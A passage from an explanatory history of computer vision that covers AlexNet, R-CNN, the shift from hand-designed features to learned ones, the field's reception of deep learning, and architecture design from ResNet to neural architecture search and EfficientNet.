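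- **Dropout.** At each training step, the program set the output of each unit in layers 6 and 7 to zero with probability 0.5. A unit could then not depend on the presence of any particular other unit. For testing, the program kept all units and halved their outputs. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

Without either one, the network overfitted substantially.

After the first two layers, the network also has a step that resembles HOG's contrast normalisation. The program divides each output a by an amount that depends on S, the sum of the squared outputs of five neighbouring filters at the same position:

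b = a / (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

A filter's output of 100 becomes 43.9 if the other four filters output zero, but 23.2 if they also output 100. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote this formula by hand and chose its constants by testing them on validation images.

### The result and what contributed to it

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 15.3%. The second-best entry, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors, had an error of 26.2%. AlexNet's 15.3% came from averaging seven networks, two of which were first trained on all 15 million images then in ImageNet. Averaging five networks trained only on the challenge data gave 16.4%, and a single network gave 18.2%. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists 16.4% as the winner's error.

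Krizhevsky and colleagues measured how much several of their choices reduced the top-5 error:

| Choice | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Averaging five networks | 1.8 |
| Averaging the predictions for ten patches of each test image | 1.3 |
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, on two GPUs | 1.2 |
| Normalising outputs across neighbouring filters | 1.2 |
| Pooling areas that overlap | 0.3 |

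None of these comes close to explaining the gap of about ten points. A single network without averaging had an error of 18.3% on the 2010 test images, 7.4 points lower than the best system with Fisher vectors.

Depth mattered more, since removing any one of the middle convolutional layers raised top-1 error, the share of images for which the single best guess is wrong, by about two points. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, rebuilt the network, obtained a top-5 error of 18.1% on the validation images, and retrained it without some of its layers. Removing layers 3 and 4 raised the error to 22.1%, and removing layers 6 and 7 raised it to 22.4%. Removing all four raised it to 50.1%, far more than the two separate increases combined. This shallow network got 71% of its own training images wrong on the first guess, so its errors came from representing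 the categories poorly, not from overfitting. By contrast, removing only layer 7, with its 16.8 million weights, raised the error by just 0.3 points.

### The objection that the gain might be confined to ImageNet

Researchers vigorously debated the significance of the result at the workshop that followed the 2012 challenge. According to Girshick and colleagues, the central question was whether success on ImageNet would carry over to object detection on PASCAL. There was good reason to doubt that it would, because a detector must locate objects as well as classify them, and PASCAL photographs show whole scenes, while ImageNet photographs mostly show one object near the centre. PASCAL also had far too few images to train a network of this size.

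Some early evidence supported the doubters. Zeiler and Fergus took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its first seven layers fixed, and trained a new final layer to classify the PASCAL 2012 images. Its mean score was 79.0, compared with 82.2 for the best existing system, although it did better on five of the 20 categories. They pointed out that their final layer could give only one label per image, a handicap when a photograph contains several objects.

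Girshick and colleagues tested the question directly with a detector called R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features". It works in four steps:

1. A hand-designed program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object.
2. The detector stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, whatever its original shape.
3. AlexNet turns the region into 4,096 features.
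4. A linear SVM for each category scores the features, and the program discards regions that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

Because there was little PASCAL data, they trained the network in two stages. They first trained it to classify the 1.2 million ImageNet images. They then replaced its last layer with one for the 20 PASCAL categories and the background, and continued training on regions of PASCAL images at a tenth of the original learning rate. This second stage is called fine-tuning.

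On the PASCAL 2010 test images, R-CNN had a mean average precision of 53.7%. The latest deformable part models, which use HOG, scored 33.4%, and the previous leader, SegDPM, scored 40.4%. The most informative comparison is with the Amsterdam system, which used the same program as R-CNN to propose regions but described them with SIFT and visual words. It scored 35.1%, even though its classifier was more elaborate than R-CNN's and it used far more numbers to describe each region. R-CNN's learned features therefore account for most of the difference between the two systems.

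Results on the 2007 test images separate the effects further:

| System | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| DetectorNet, a network that predicts the positions of objects directly | 30.5 |
| Deformable part models with HOG | 33.7 |
| Deformable part models with features learned in one layer, without labels | 34.3 |
| R-CNN, network trained only on ImageNet | 46.2 |
| R-CNN after fine-tuning | 54.2 |
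| The same, with a learned adjustment of the boxes | 58.5 |
| The same, with a 16-layer network in place of AlexNet | 66.0 |

A deep network clearly beat HOG when it was trained on many labelled images and applied to regions that another program had proposed. Even without fine-tuning, this combination scored 12.5 points more than the best HOG detector in the table. Learning the features was not enough by itself. A single layer of features learned without labels was barely better than HOG, although its developers had measured a gain of 4 points over their own weaker baseline. A deep network could do worse than HOG if it had to predict the boxes directly.

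Girshick and colleagues also found that, compared with the part models, a larger share of R-CNN's false alarms had the right category but a badly placed box, and a smaller share confused an object with the background or another category. They corrected many of these boxes with a linear model, an idea they took from the part models.

### Using the same features for other tasks

The features also worked for tasks other than detection. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) used OverFeat, a publicly available network trained on ImageNet, without changing its weights. They took 4,096 outputs from one of its last layers and trained only a linear SVM for each task except image retrieval, where the program must find other photographs of the same object. For retrieval, they compared the distances between feature lists.

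| Task | Plain features | With extra processing | Best rival without network features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, PASCAL 2007 | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| 200 bird species | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |
| Attributes of people, such as "has glasses" | 70.8 | 73.0 | 69.9 |
| Retrieving Oxford buildings | 32.2 | 68.0 | 81.7 |
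| Retrieving sculptures | 24.1 | 42.3 | 45.4 |

For the first five tasks, the extra processing consisted mainly of cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of the images. The network features won on all five with this processing, but without it they lost to the best rival on scenes, birds and flowers. Some rivals used extra information, such as labels for the birds' body parts and outlines separating each flower from its background.

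Lowe had designed SIFT for problems like retrieving a particular building, and the best SIFT-based methods kept a clear lead on one collection of building photographs. Network features were slightly ahead on three other retrieval collections, of Paris buildings, holiday photographs and household objects. But Razavian and colleagues excluded systems that check whether matched points fit together in three dimensions, and the strongest retrieval systems did this.

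### What the layers detect

The filters in AlexNet's first layer work directly on pixels, so researchers can display them as small pictures. Most of the 96 respond to edges or stripes of a particular direction and width, and others respond to blobs of colour. Training therefore produced measurements much like the oriented gradients of SIFT and HOG, though nobody had designed the filters to detect edges. In every training run, the filters on one GPU mostly ignored colour, while those on the other mostly responded to it.

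Later layers are harder to display because they work on the outputs of other filters. Zeiler and Fergus took one output at a time, set all others in the layer to zero, and reversed each step of the network down to the pixels, using the recorded positions of the maxima to undo the pooling. The resulting picture shows which parts of the image caused the output. They also trained a linear classifier on the outputs of each layer and tested it on Caltech-101.

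| Layer | Patterns that cause strong outputs | Accuracy of a classifier on this layer, % |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Edges, blobs of colour | 44.8 |
| 2 | Corners, combinations of edges and colours | 66.2 |
| 3 | Textures such as mesh, text | 72.3 |
| 4 | Dog faces, birds' legs | 76.6 |
| 5 | Whole objects, such as keyboards and dogs in various poses | 86.2 |

The edge filters, which most resemble the hand-designed features, gave the lowest accuracy. Most of the network's advantage came from the later layers. Hand-designed systems had only simple counterparts to these layers, such as histograms and templates.

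*What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) warns that interpreting such pictures is partly subjective, because it usually depends on visual inspection by the method's inventors. Zeiler and Fergus also ran a more objective check. They covered different parts of a photograph with a grey square and recorded how the network's output changed. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, hiding the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network classified the image as "tennis ball" instead. Hiding the part of an image that appeared in a feature's visualisation also greatly reduced that feature's output.

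The pictures also helped improve the design. Zeiler and Fergus saw that AlexNet's first layer had filters for very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and that moving the filters four pixels at a time caused artefacts in the second layer. They reduced the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the step to two. The top-5 error of a single network fell from 18.1% to 16.5%.

### Part models as convolutional networks

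The older detectors and the new networks had much in common, so 2012 was not a complete break. In *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014) rewrote each step of a part model as a network layer. The root and part filters were already convolutions, but applied to HOG features instead of pixels.

The springs turned out to be a form of pooling. Ordinary max pooling takes the highest response f within k steps of a position p:

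M(p) = max f(q), over positions q within k steps of p

A part model takes the highest response after subtracting a penalty for distance:

D(p) = max [f(q) − d(p − q)], over all positions q

In the previous chapter's example, a head filter scored 2.0 at its ideal position and 5.0 three steps away, which the spring's penalty reduced to 4.1. Max pooling would give 2.0 if its window reached two steps and 5.0 if it reached three. Max pooling is therefore equivalent to a spring whose penalty is zero inside the window and infinite outside it. The earlier spring has the advantage that training can set its stiffness, whereas designers fix the size of a pooling window.

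The remaining steps also have equivalents in a convolutional network. Adding each part's score at the right offset from the root is a convolution with a filter of zeros and ones, and choosing the best of several templates is another maximum operation. The first five layers of AlexNet could therefore replace HOG at the bottom of the model. This change raised mean average precision on the 2007 images from 33.7 to 45.2.

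Part of this gain came from a difference in training rather than from the features. Unlike the standard part models, the new model also trained on badly placed boxes as examples of what not to detect. Without that change, it scored 38.8, still 5 points more than the HOG version.

Learned features also removed most of the need for parts, a hand-designed structure that had compensated for the weaknesses of hand-designed features. With HOG, adding eight parts to each template raised the score from 25.2 to 33.7. With learned features, adding parts raised it only from 43.3 to 44.4, and the best version had no parts, only a small max pooling step. Girshick and colleagues had suspected that the filters in the fifth layer already acted as parts, since some of them responded to faces or cat heads. Some researchers still returned to movable parts. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network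 for Object Detection* (2017) describes a detector with movable parts inside a network trained end to end, without labels for the parts.

### Data, computing power and method

The runner-up in 2012 could train on the same 1.2 million labelled images, so more data alone cannot explain the result. But the network depended on those images much more than its rivals did. Zeiler and Fergus tested this kind of dependence on Caltech-101, using 30 training images per category. A network trained only on those images reached 46.5% accuracy. The same architecture reached 86.5% when they first trained it on ImageNet, with the few images that appeared in both collections removed, and then retrained only the last layer on Caltech-101. The best earlier method had reached 84.3%. On the similar Caltech-256 benchmark, the pre-trained network needed only six images per category to beat the leading method, which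 had used 60.

These experiments partly contradict Lowe's expectation that using learned features would depend on each category's own training data. Learned features could be used for a category with six examples if the network had learned them from a million photographs of other things.

Beyond that size, more data helped less. Pre-training a network with one extra layer on 15 million images reduced the top-5 error of a single network from 18.2% to 16.6%.

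Training such a network was practical only with enough computing power. In 2011, Dan Cireșan and colleagues at the Swiss institute IDSIA trained convolutional networks on GPUs about 60 times faster than on an ordinary processor. At that ratio, AlexNet's five to six days of training would have taken roughly a year without GPUs. But GPUs alone were not enough to change how most researchers worked. Cireșan's networks had already set records on small-image benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, yet computer-vision researchers kept using hand-designed features on full-size photographs.

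AlexNet's main components, shared filters, pooling and backpropagation, all date from the 1980s or earlier. Its newer parts made it practical to use the data and the hardware. ReLUs shortened training, and dropout and data augmentation allowed a network with far more weights than 1.2 million labels could otherwise support. After 2012, the challenge's training set stayed about the same size, yet the best top-5 error fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained person. Better architectures and more computing must explain most of that progress.

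In the epilogue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues gave much of the credit to those who had spent years developing convolutional networks, but called the ImageNet dataset "the essential missing ingredient". None of these experiments varied data, computing power and method independently, and the three interact: a large network overfits without enough data and is impractical to train without fast hardware. Still, the order of events supports their judgement about the dataset, because convolutional networks and GPU programs for training them both existed by 2011, but hand-designed features remained dominant until researchers applied the two to ImageNet.

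### What people still designed

People no longer wrote the formulas that turned pixels into features, but they still chose the number of layers, the size of the filters, the pooling and the normalisation formula. Krizhevsky and colleagues also lowered the learning rate by hand three times during training, each time the validation error stopped improving.

Some of the knowledge in the old descriptors also moved into the training data. SIFT was designed to tolerate small shifts and changes in lighting. Krizhevsky and colleagues still had to decide which changes their network should ignore, but they trained it to ignore them by using shifted photographs with altered colours.

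R-CNN kept more hand-designed steps than AlexNet. Its developers trained the network, the SVMs and the box adjustment separately. They also chose by experiment the overlap with an object below which a region counted as background. They settled on 0.3, and raising the threshold to 0.5 lowered mean average precision by 5 points. Selective search ran before all the learned stages, so the detector could not find an object that the search had missed. The search found about 98% of the objects in PASCAL images, but only 91.6% in the more varied images of the ImageNet detection task.

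## How computer vision researchers came to accept learned features

Before 2012, most computer-vision researchers regarded neural networks as an old idea that had failed on photographs. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley, recalled an inside joke in Communications of the ACM in 2017 that putting "neural networks" in a title hurt a paper's chances at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NIPS). Pascal Fua of the Swiss university EPFL said in RSIP Vision's *CVPR Daily* (2020) that when he began his doctorate, he heard that the networks did not work and that he should not touch them. He followed the advice, so he knew very little about them in 2012.

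### The evidence on the sceptics' side

The sceptics had results to point to. In 2008 LeCun, in *Panel on Shape Representation*, urged a workshop on object recognition to learn its features, but admitted that this had not worked as well for objects as for handwriting. His slides gave these recognition rates on Caltech-101:

| System | Recognition rate, % |
|---|---|
| Convolutional network trained only with labels | 20 |
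| Convolutional network trained first without labels | 54 |
| One layer of learned filters, with normalisation | 58 |
| Similar system with hand-specified filters | 59 |

Jean Ponce, another panel member, reported in his slides that a system built on hand-designed descriptors scored 73%. Caltech-101 has few images per category, and LeCun said that convolutional networks trained with labels did well at recognizing objects only when there were few classes and many examples. But nobody had yet shown that more examples would close a gap of this size.

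He argued from the history of neighbouring fields. Researchers in speech and handwriting recognition had also spent decades looking for good features, then tried structural methods without learning, which failed. They succeeded once they had a lot of data and trained the stages of the system together. By his account, image recognition researchers had been looking for features since 1965. He thought people could design the first layer of a vision system but not the later ones, and AlexNet's learned filters later supported this view.

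Feature design still drew enthusiasm a few months before AlexNet. *CVPR 2012 Highlights from Andrej Karpathy* (Karpathy, 2012) opens with FREAK, a new descriptor that compares pairs of brightness values in a blurred image patch and stores one bit for each comparison. Karpathy liked its speed, its link to a model of the retina and its well-written public code.

### The dispute over a CVPR paper

Early in 2012, LeCun withdrew a paper from the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), the field's leading conference, and complained about the reviews in a letter that became public. The paper described a system for scene parsing, which means labelling every pixel of a photograph with the kind of thing it belongs to. The system beat the published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times faster than its rivals, so LeCun had expected a good reception. It also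 learned all its features, and he was astonished that the reviewers counted this against it. He announced that he would stop submitting papers to computer vision conferences.

In the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton wrote that a computer vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. This account comes from advocates of neural networks, and the reviewers might have described their reasons differently.

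The objection makes more sense given what people had learned from hand-designed features. Felzenszwalb and colleagues could simplify HOG because they knew what each of its numbers stood for. A reviewer who wanted papers to add to that kind of knowledge would have found little in a list of trained weights. But this was a poor reason to reject a system that was faster and more accurate than the alternatives, and researchers soon found ways to learn from trained networks. By 2013 Zeiler and Fergus had used pictures of a network's filters to find and correct faults in its design.

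LeCun was an established figure at CVPR and had been its programme chair in 2006, according to his biography on the CVPR (2015) website. On his own site, he proposed changing the review system so that authors would put papers in an open repository, where competing groups of reviewers would publish anonymous reviews. From 2013, he and Yoshua Bengio led a new conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). According to KDnuggets' *The ICLR Experiment* (2016), ICLR authors had to post their papers publicly on the day they submitted them, so everyone could later see which ones the conference had rejected. In 2015 CVPR invited LeCun to give a plenary lecture.

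### Reactions in Florence

Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, was losing confidence in it by 2012. The winners of the first two challenges had used support vector machines, and the second had barely improved on the first. When a neural network won the third by about ten points, she could hardly believe it. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes her memoir, which says most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". She had planned to miss the workshop in Florence where the organisers would announce the results, because she had a baby at home, but she changed her mind and made the twenty-hour journey.

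Krizhevsky presented AlexNet in October at the European Conference on Computer Vision. The journalist Cade Metz reports that LeCun then stood up and called the result an unequivocal turning point for computer vision, adding, "This is proof."

*Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018), a history of neural networks and their rivals, quotes a French vision researcher's less solemn account. In this account, senior researchers protested that the method could not work for recognising objects. Someone asked Krizhevsky whether his model gave the same answer when the image moved, and he did not understand the question, so LeCun answered for him. Li asked LeCun whether these networks differed from the ones he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. The researcher said that the established people in the room were used to explaining why they had built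 each step as they did, and saw ten years of refinement "more or less thrown out the window".

This interview took place more than five years after the event, and the researcher got some details wrong, giving AlexNet 100 million parameters instead of 60 million and describing Krizhevsky as if he were 17. The account is better evidence of how the announcement felt to the people whose work it displaced than of exactly what was said.

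### What persuaded the sceptics

Malik counted himself among the sceptics. Before 2012, he told Hinton that vision researchers would only believe results on the real-world datasets they used themselves. They regarded CIFAR and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, as toys. Malik likes to think this conversation helped inspire AlexNet.

Malik was also in the room in Florence, where he found everyone impressed but divided. They did not know whether the result would carry over to object detection, whether other groups could reproduce it, or whether they could rely on gradient descent when it finds only local minima. Sceptics and believers went back to their laboratories to find out. Girshick and colleagues, including Malik, answered the question about detection with R-CNN, and Zeiler and Fergus showed that another group could reproduce AlexNet's error rate. On local minima, Malik conceded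 in 2017 that there was still no convincing theory, but he was content that students and company engineers kept getting the training to work in many different settings.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton made replication easier by publishing their GPU code. In a reprint of their paper, they recalled that the field switched to deep networks within a year or two.

Good benchmark results had not been enough to persuade researchers before AlexNet; LeCun's withdrawn paper, for example, had led on three datasets. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose group at IDSIA trained the GPU networks of 2011, disputed the claim that researchers had forsaken convolutional networks until AlexNet. He pointed to a traffic-sign contest that such a network had won in 2011. But traffic signs are flat and standardised and come in few types, so a sceptic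 could dismiss that result, just as they could with handwritten digits. That objection was harder to make about ImageNet's varied photographs, and AlexNet's ten-point margin was far larger than the usual yearly gain.

Even so, the result only persuaded researchers such as Malik that the question was worth investigating. The experiments they then ran settled it.

### Two attempts to measure the change

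Recollections like these come from a few prominent people, several of whom had a stake in the outcome. Cardon and colleagues therefore also used citation data. In February 2018 they searched Web of Science, a database of scholarly publications. Terms such as "expert system" returned 65,522 publications on symbolic AI, which programs a computer with explicit rules and symbols. Terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning" returned 106,278 publications on neural networks. They compared how many cited works belonged to each tradition from 1935 to 2005, adjusting for the total number of publications in the database.

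In Cardon and colleagues' comparison, neural networks led in the early years of cybernetics, the study of self-correcting machines that began in the 1940s. Symbolic AI prevailed from the mid-1960s to the early 1990s, and neural networks have led since the mid-1990s. Cardon and colleagues emphasise the role of money, machines and alliances in these reversals, not only the merits of each theory. Between 1964 and 1974, a small group of symbolic AI researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of the AI funding from the US Air Force and the military research agency ARPA. The later return of neural networks depended on large datasets, cheaper computing and researchers' long effort to redesign their machines so that data, instead of a programmer's rules, determined what the machines did.

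The date of the last reversal is puzzling, because Malik and others remember the 1990s and 2000s as the low point for neural networks. The way the curve is built may explain it. The curve starts in 1935, decades before most of the search terms existed, so it appears to place each cited work in the year it was published. If so, a 1998 neural network paper that most people first cited after 2012 raises the curve in 1998, and the boom after AlexNet makes neural networks look more popular in the preceding years than they seemed at the time.

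The two camps also do not match the two sides in computer vision. A map of the 100 authors cited most often in AI publications places Vladimir Vapnik, who developed the support vector machine, in the same group as LeCun and Hinton. A HOG detector with a support vector machine was already a learning system, and its designers were not programming rules of logic. But as the French researcher remarked, they shared the symbolic camp's belief that one should be able to explain each step.

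Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, looked at computer vision directly. They wanted to know how far CVPR papers followed the advice in Sutton's essay, which favours general methods that use more computing over built-in human knowledge. They sampled about 200 papers from each year between 2005 and 2024 and gave the titles and abstracts to three language models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five scales:

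- learning from data over human engineering
- search over hand-made heuristics
- ability to improve with more computing
- generality over specialised methods
- reliance on basic principles of mathematics and computation over imitation of human intelligence

Scores for learning and for use of computing rose throughout the period, most steeply from 2015 to 2020. Scores for search did not rise in the same way. If the ratings are right, the change at CVPR as a whole came later than the "year or two" that Hinton's team remembered. Part of the change may reflect new researchers joining the field rather than established ones changing their minds, because the conference grew from 468 papers in 2012 to 2,716 in 2024.

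Yousefi and Collins also compared the scores with citation counts. For papers from 2015, the sum of the five scores accounted for 17% of the variation in the logarithm of the citation count, and each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. They found no measurable relation for papers from 2011 or 2021. The 2015 relation cannot show that following Sutton's advice made a paper influential, because a fashionable topic would produce the same pattern.

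The ratings deserve moderate trust at most. No human experts scored the papers, so the only check was whether the models agreed with one another. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.69 for learning, between 0.57 and 0.59 for the next three scales, and 0.18 for basic principles. Two of the three models came from the same company, and all three were trained on text written after deep learning became dominant, so their agreement could reflect a shared bias. The instructions also listed "deep learning" and "neural networks" as examples of learning, and "hand-crafted features" as an example of engineering, so an abstract that mentioned a neural network would score high on learning almost by definition.

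The search scores show another weakness in the ratings. The instructions counted gradient descent as search, and nearly every deep network learns by gradient descent, so the scores should have risen as deep networks became more common. They did not, probably because abstracts seldom mention the training algorithm. The ratings are a reasonable record of what authors chose to emphasise, and for learned features they agree with the other evidence.

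### What happened to the skill of feature design

Researchers had produced SIFT, HOG and FREAK by knowing which measurements of an image patch stay stable when the light or viewpoint changes, and how to tune them. This was the expertise that lost most of its value. Fua described 2012 as a tsunami that LeCun and a few others said would sweep the classical researchers away, and a couple of difficult years followed. "It would appear that the dinosaurs learned how to swim", Fua said in 2020, when his laboratory had six papers at CVPR.

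Knowledge about the world was still valuable when researchers could give it to a network instead of having the network learn it from examples. Some of Fua's recent papers concerned epipolar constraints, the geometric rules that limit where a point seen in one photograph can appear in another taken from a different position. His group was building these rules into deep networks. Malik similarly stressed that R-CNN depended on region proposals, an idea from computer vision. Researchers could still use their knowledge of the problem to tell a network where to look, even though the network now learned its own features.

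Other effort moved into building datasets, which had little prestige at first. In 2007 a mentor told Li that she had taken the idea of ImageNet "way too far", and in 2009 CVPR gave the dataset a poster instead of a talk. Li and her student Jia Deng had calculated that student helpers would need more than 18 years to label the images. Online workers finished in two years, with three people checking each image. Researchers still had to make design choices, such as which categories to include and how to make cheap labels reliable, and these choices affected what networks later trained on the dataset learned.

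Designing and training networks became a skill, and Malik called getting gradient descent to work well an art. Unlike skill in designing descriptors, this skill carried over from one kind of data to another, so people could enter the field without having spent years on vision. The French researcher's complaint that Krizhevsky knew nothing about vision can also be read as a sign of how easy it had become to enter. Published code made it easier still, because a newcomer could start from a working network.

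Published code had also helped hand-designed features spread, as Karpathy's praise for FREAK shows, and PASCAL had given their designers a common test. These habits probably sped up the change, since researchers already had an agreed way to compare a stranger's method with their own. In *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, Li and Krishna (2022) give much of the credit for progress in object recognition to shared goals of this kind, which drew many groups to the same critical problem. They are describing their own field's success, and Li built ImageNet, the benchmark they discuss.

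The Gradient's *Limitations of Deep Learning for Vision, and How We Might Fix Them* describes drawbacks of deep learning. Because it nearly always needed many labelled images, researchers drifted towards tasks that were easy to label instead of those that mattered most. Networks could also do well on a benchmark but fail badly on photographs from elsewhere. In Caltech-101, for example, fish were easy to detect because no other objects had similar backgrounds. Someone designing a descriptor by hand could choose to ignore the background, but a network uses it whenever it helps to predict the label, unless someone notices and changes the data.

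## Network architectures: hand design against automatic search

After 2012, much of the effort that had gone into descriptors went into the architecture of networks such as AlexNet. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, described a shift "from feature designing to architecture designing" and proposed automating architecture design as well. By then, people had come up with several ideas that later networks, including those designed by programs, kept using.

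### Small filters, parallel branches and shortcuts

The two best classification entries in the 2014 ImageNet challenge were much deeper than AlexNet, which had eight layers. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) built networks of 16 to 19 layers, known as VGG, from filters of only 3 by 3 pixels. Two such filters in a row cover the same area as one 5 by 5 filter, because the second combines nine outputs that each cover 3 by 3 pixels. The pair has 18 weights instead of 25, and the network can apply a non-linear function between the two filters.

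The winner was GoogLeNet, a 22-layer network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described in *Going Deeper with Convolutions*. Each of its nine main building blocks applies 1 by 1, 3 by 3 and 5 by 5 filters and a pooling step to the same input in parallel, then joins the results, as *Learning Abstract Classes using Deep Learning* (2016) explains. The designer doesn't have to pick one filter size for each layer, but the larger filters need many weights. For example, a 5 by 5 layer that turns 256 maps into 64 needs 25 × 256 × 64 = 409,600 weights. GoogLeNet first reduces the number of maps with 1 by 1 filters, which only combine the values of different maps at the same position. Going from 256 maps to 32 takes 8,192 weights and the 5 by 5 layer then takes 51,200, for a total of 59,392.

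In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) found that adding more layers to a network eventually stopped helping. They trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on ImageNet, then trained both again with shortcuts added. The table gives the top-1 error on the validation images.

| Layers | Plain network, % | Network with shortcuts, % |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
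| 34 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The plain 34-layer network also had a higher training error than the 18-layer one, so overfitting was not the cause. Training for three times as many steps did not help. The deeper network could have matched the shallower one by copying its 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged, but gradient descent did not find this solution or a better one.

A shortcut, or residual connection, carries the input x of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the output:

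y = F(x) + x

The layers in the block now only have to learn F(x), the difference between the desired output and the input. If the block receives 10 and the best output is 10.5, the layers must produce 0.5. If the best output is 10, training only has to push the weights towards zero, whereas a plain block would have to find weights that reproduce every input map exactly through a non-linear function. Kaiming He and colleagues found that the layers' outputs were generally smaller with shortcuts than without, which fits the idea that each block makes a small correction.

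A popular alternative explanation is that the shortcut gives the gradient a direct way back to the early layers, because the slope of F(x) + x is F′(x) + 1. Without the shortcut, passing back through 16 blocks with a slope of 0.5 each would shrink the gradient to about 0.000015 of its size. He and colleagues doubted that shrinking gradients held back their plain networks. They had used batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs during training, and the gradients they measured were of a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks improve extremely slowly, but left the reason for future work.

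"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" used shortcuts to train a 152-layer network that needed less arithmetic than VGG. A combination of six residual networks won the 2015 ImageNet challenge with a top-5 error of 3.57%. But adding layers did not always reduce test error. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, a 1,202-layer network had a training error below 0.1% but a test error of 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network.

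### How a program can design a network

Zoph and Le's method, neural architecture search, needs a search space, which is a list of the choices open to the program. In their simplest experiment on CIFAR-10, the filter height and width in each layer could each be 1, 3, 5 or 7, and the layer could have 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters. That gives 64 options per layer and about 10²⁷ possible 15-layer networks, not counting shortcuts between layers.

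A second neural network, the controller, makes these choices one at a time, taking its earlier choices into account. It assigns a probability to each option, such as 0.4 for a filter height of 3, and the program draws one at random according to these probabilities. The program then builds the resulting network, trains it on 45,000 images, and measures its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R is the cube of the best accuracy in the last five passes through the training data.

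Ordinary gradient descent can't improve the controller, because the choice between a 5 by 5 and a 7 by 7 filter has no slope. Zoph and Le used reinforcement learning, which adjusts the probabilities of choices according to the reward that followed:

change in controller weights ∝ (R − b) × gradient of log P(choices made)

Here P is the probability the controller assigned to its choices, and b is a running average of past results. If b is 0.75, a network with 92% accuracy gets a reward R of 0.92³ ≈ 0.779, so R − b is positive and the controller becomes more likely to make the same choices. A network with 90% accuracy gets 0.729, which is below b, so its choices become less likely. The reward measures the whole network and does not show which layer was responsible, so the controller needs a great many examples.

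The search program trained 12,800 networks, using 800 GPUs at a time. It ran for 28 days, according to *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017). That is 22,400 GPU-days, or about 61 years on a single GPU. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2018), a survey of the field, this work made architecture search a mainstream research topic.

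The program's best network had a test error of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to every layer by hand, which lowered the error to 3.65%. DenseNet, a hand-designed network that feeds each layer's output to many later layers, had reached 3.74%, and a leaner version had reached 3.46%. The search therefore roughly matched hand design, but with considerable human help. Zoph and Le had also fixed the positions of the pooling layers, decided how quickly the candidates grew deeper, and tuned the training of the winning network. Shortcuts, which the program could choose only because people had put them in the search space, mattered here too. Removing them from a 15-layer network that the program had found raised its error from 5.50% to 7.97%.

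### NASNet and EfficientNet

Running such a search directly on ImageNet would have taken far more computation, so Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10 for a small building block, called a cell, and stacked copies of it into a larger network for ImageNet. They fixed the overall layout by hand. The controller designed two cells, one of which halved the width and height of the feature maps. Each cell contained five small units, and for each unit the controller chose two inputs, an operation for each, and a way to combine the results. It chose from 13 operations that the researchers had selected from those common in published networks. The search ran on 500 GPUs for four days.

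The resulting network, NASNet, had a top-1 accuracy of 82.7% on ImageNet. This was 1.2 points higher than the best published hand-designed network, but the same as SENet, which was also hand-designed but not yet published. NASNet needed a little over half as much arithmetic as SENet.

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used a search only for a small network, EfficientNet-B0, with a score that rewarded accuracy and penalised arithmetic. Its main building block came from MobileNetV2, a network that people had designed for phones. They then enlarged B0 with a rule that they wrote themselves:

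depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, image size × 1.15^φ

Doubling the depth doubles the arithmetic, but doubling the width or the image size quadruples it. Increasing φ by one therefore multiplies the arithmetic by 1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.9. Tan and Le found the three constants by trying combinations on the small network, because searching on a large one would have taken too much computation.

| Network | Designed by | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, % | Weights, millions |
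|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, 2015 | People | 77.8 | 60 |
| SENet, 2017 | People | 82.7 | 146 |
| NASNet-A, 2017 | Search for cells, in a hand-made layout | 82.7 | 89 |
| EfficientNet-B0, 2019 | Search over hand-made blocks | 77.1 | 5.3 |
| EfficientNet-B7, 2019 | B0 enlarged by a hand-written rule | 84.3 | 66 |

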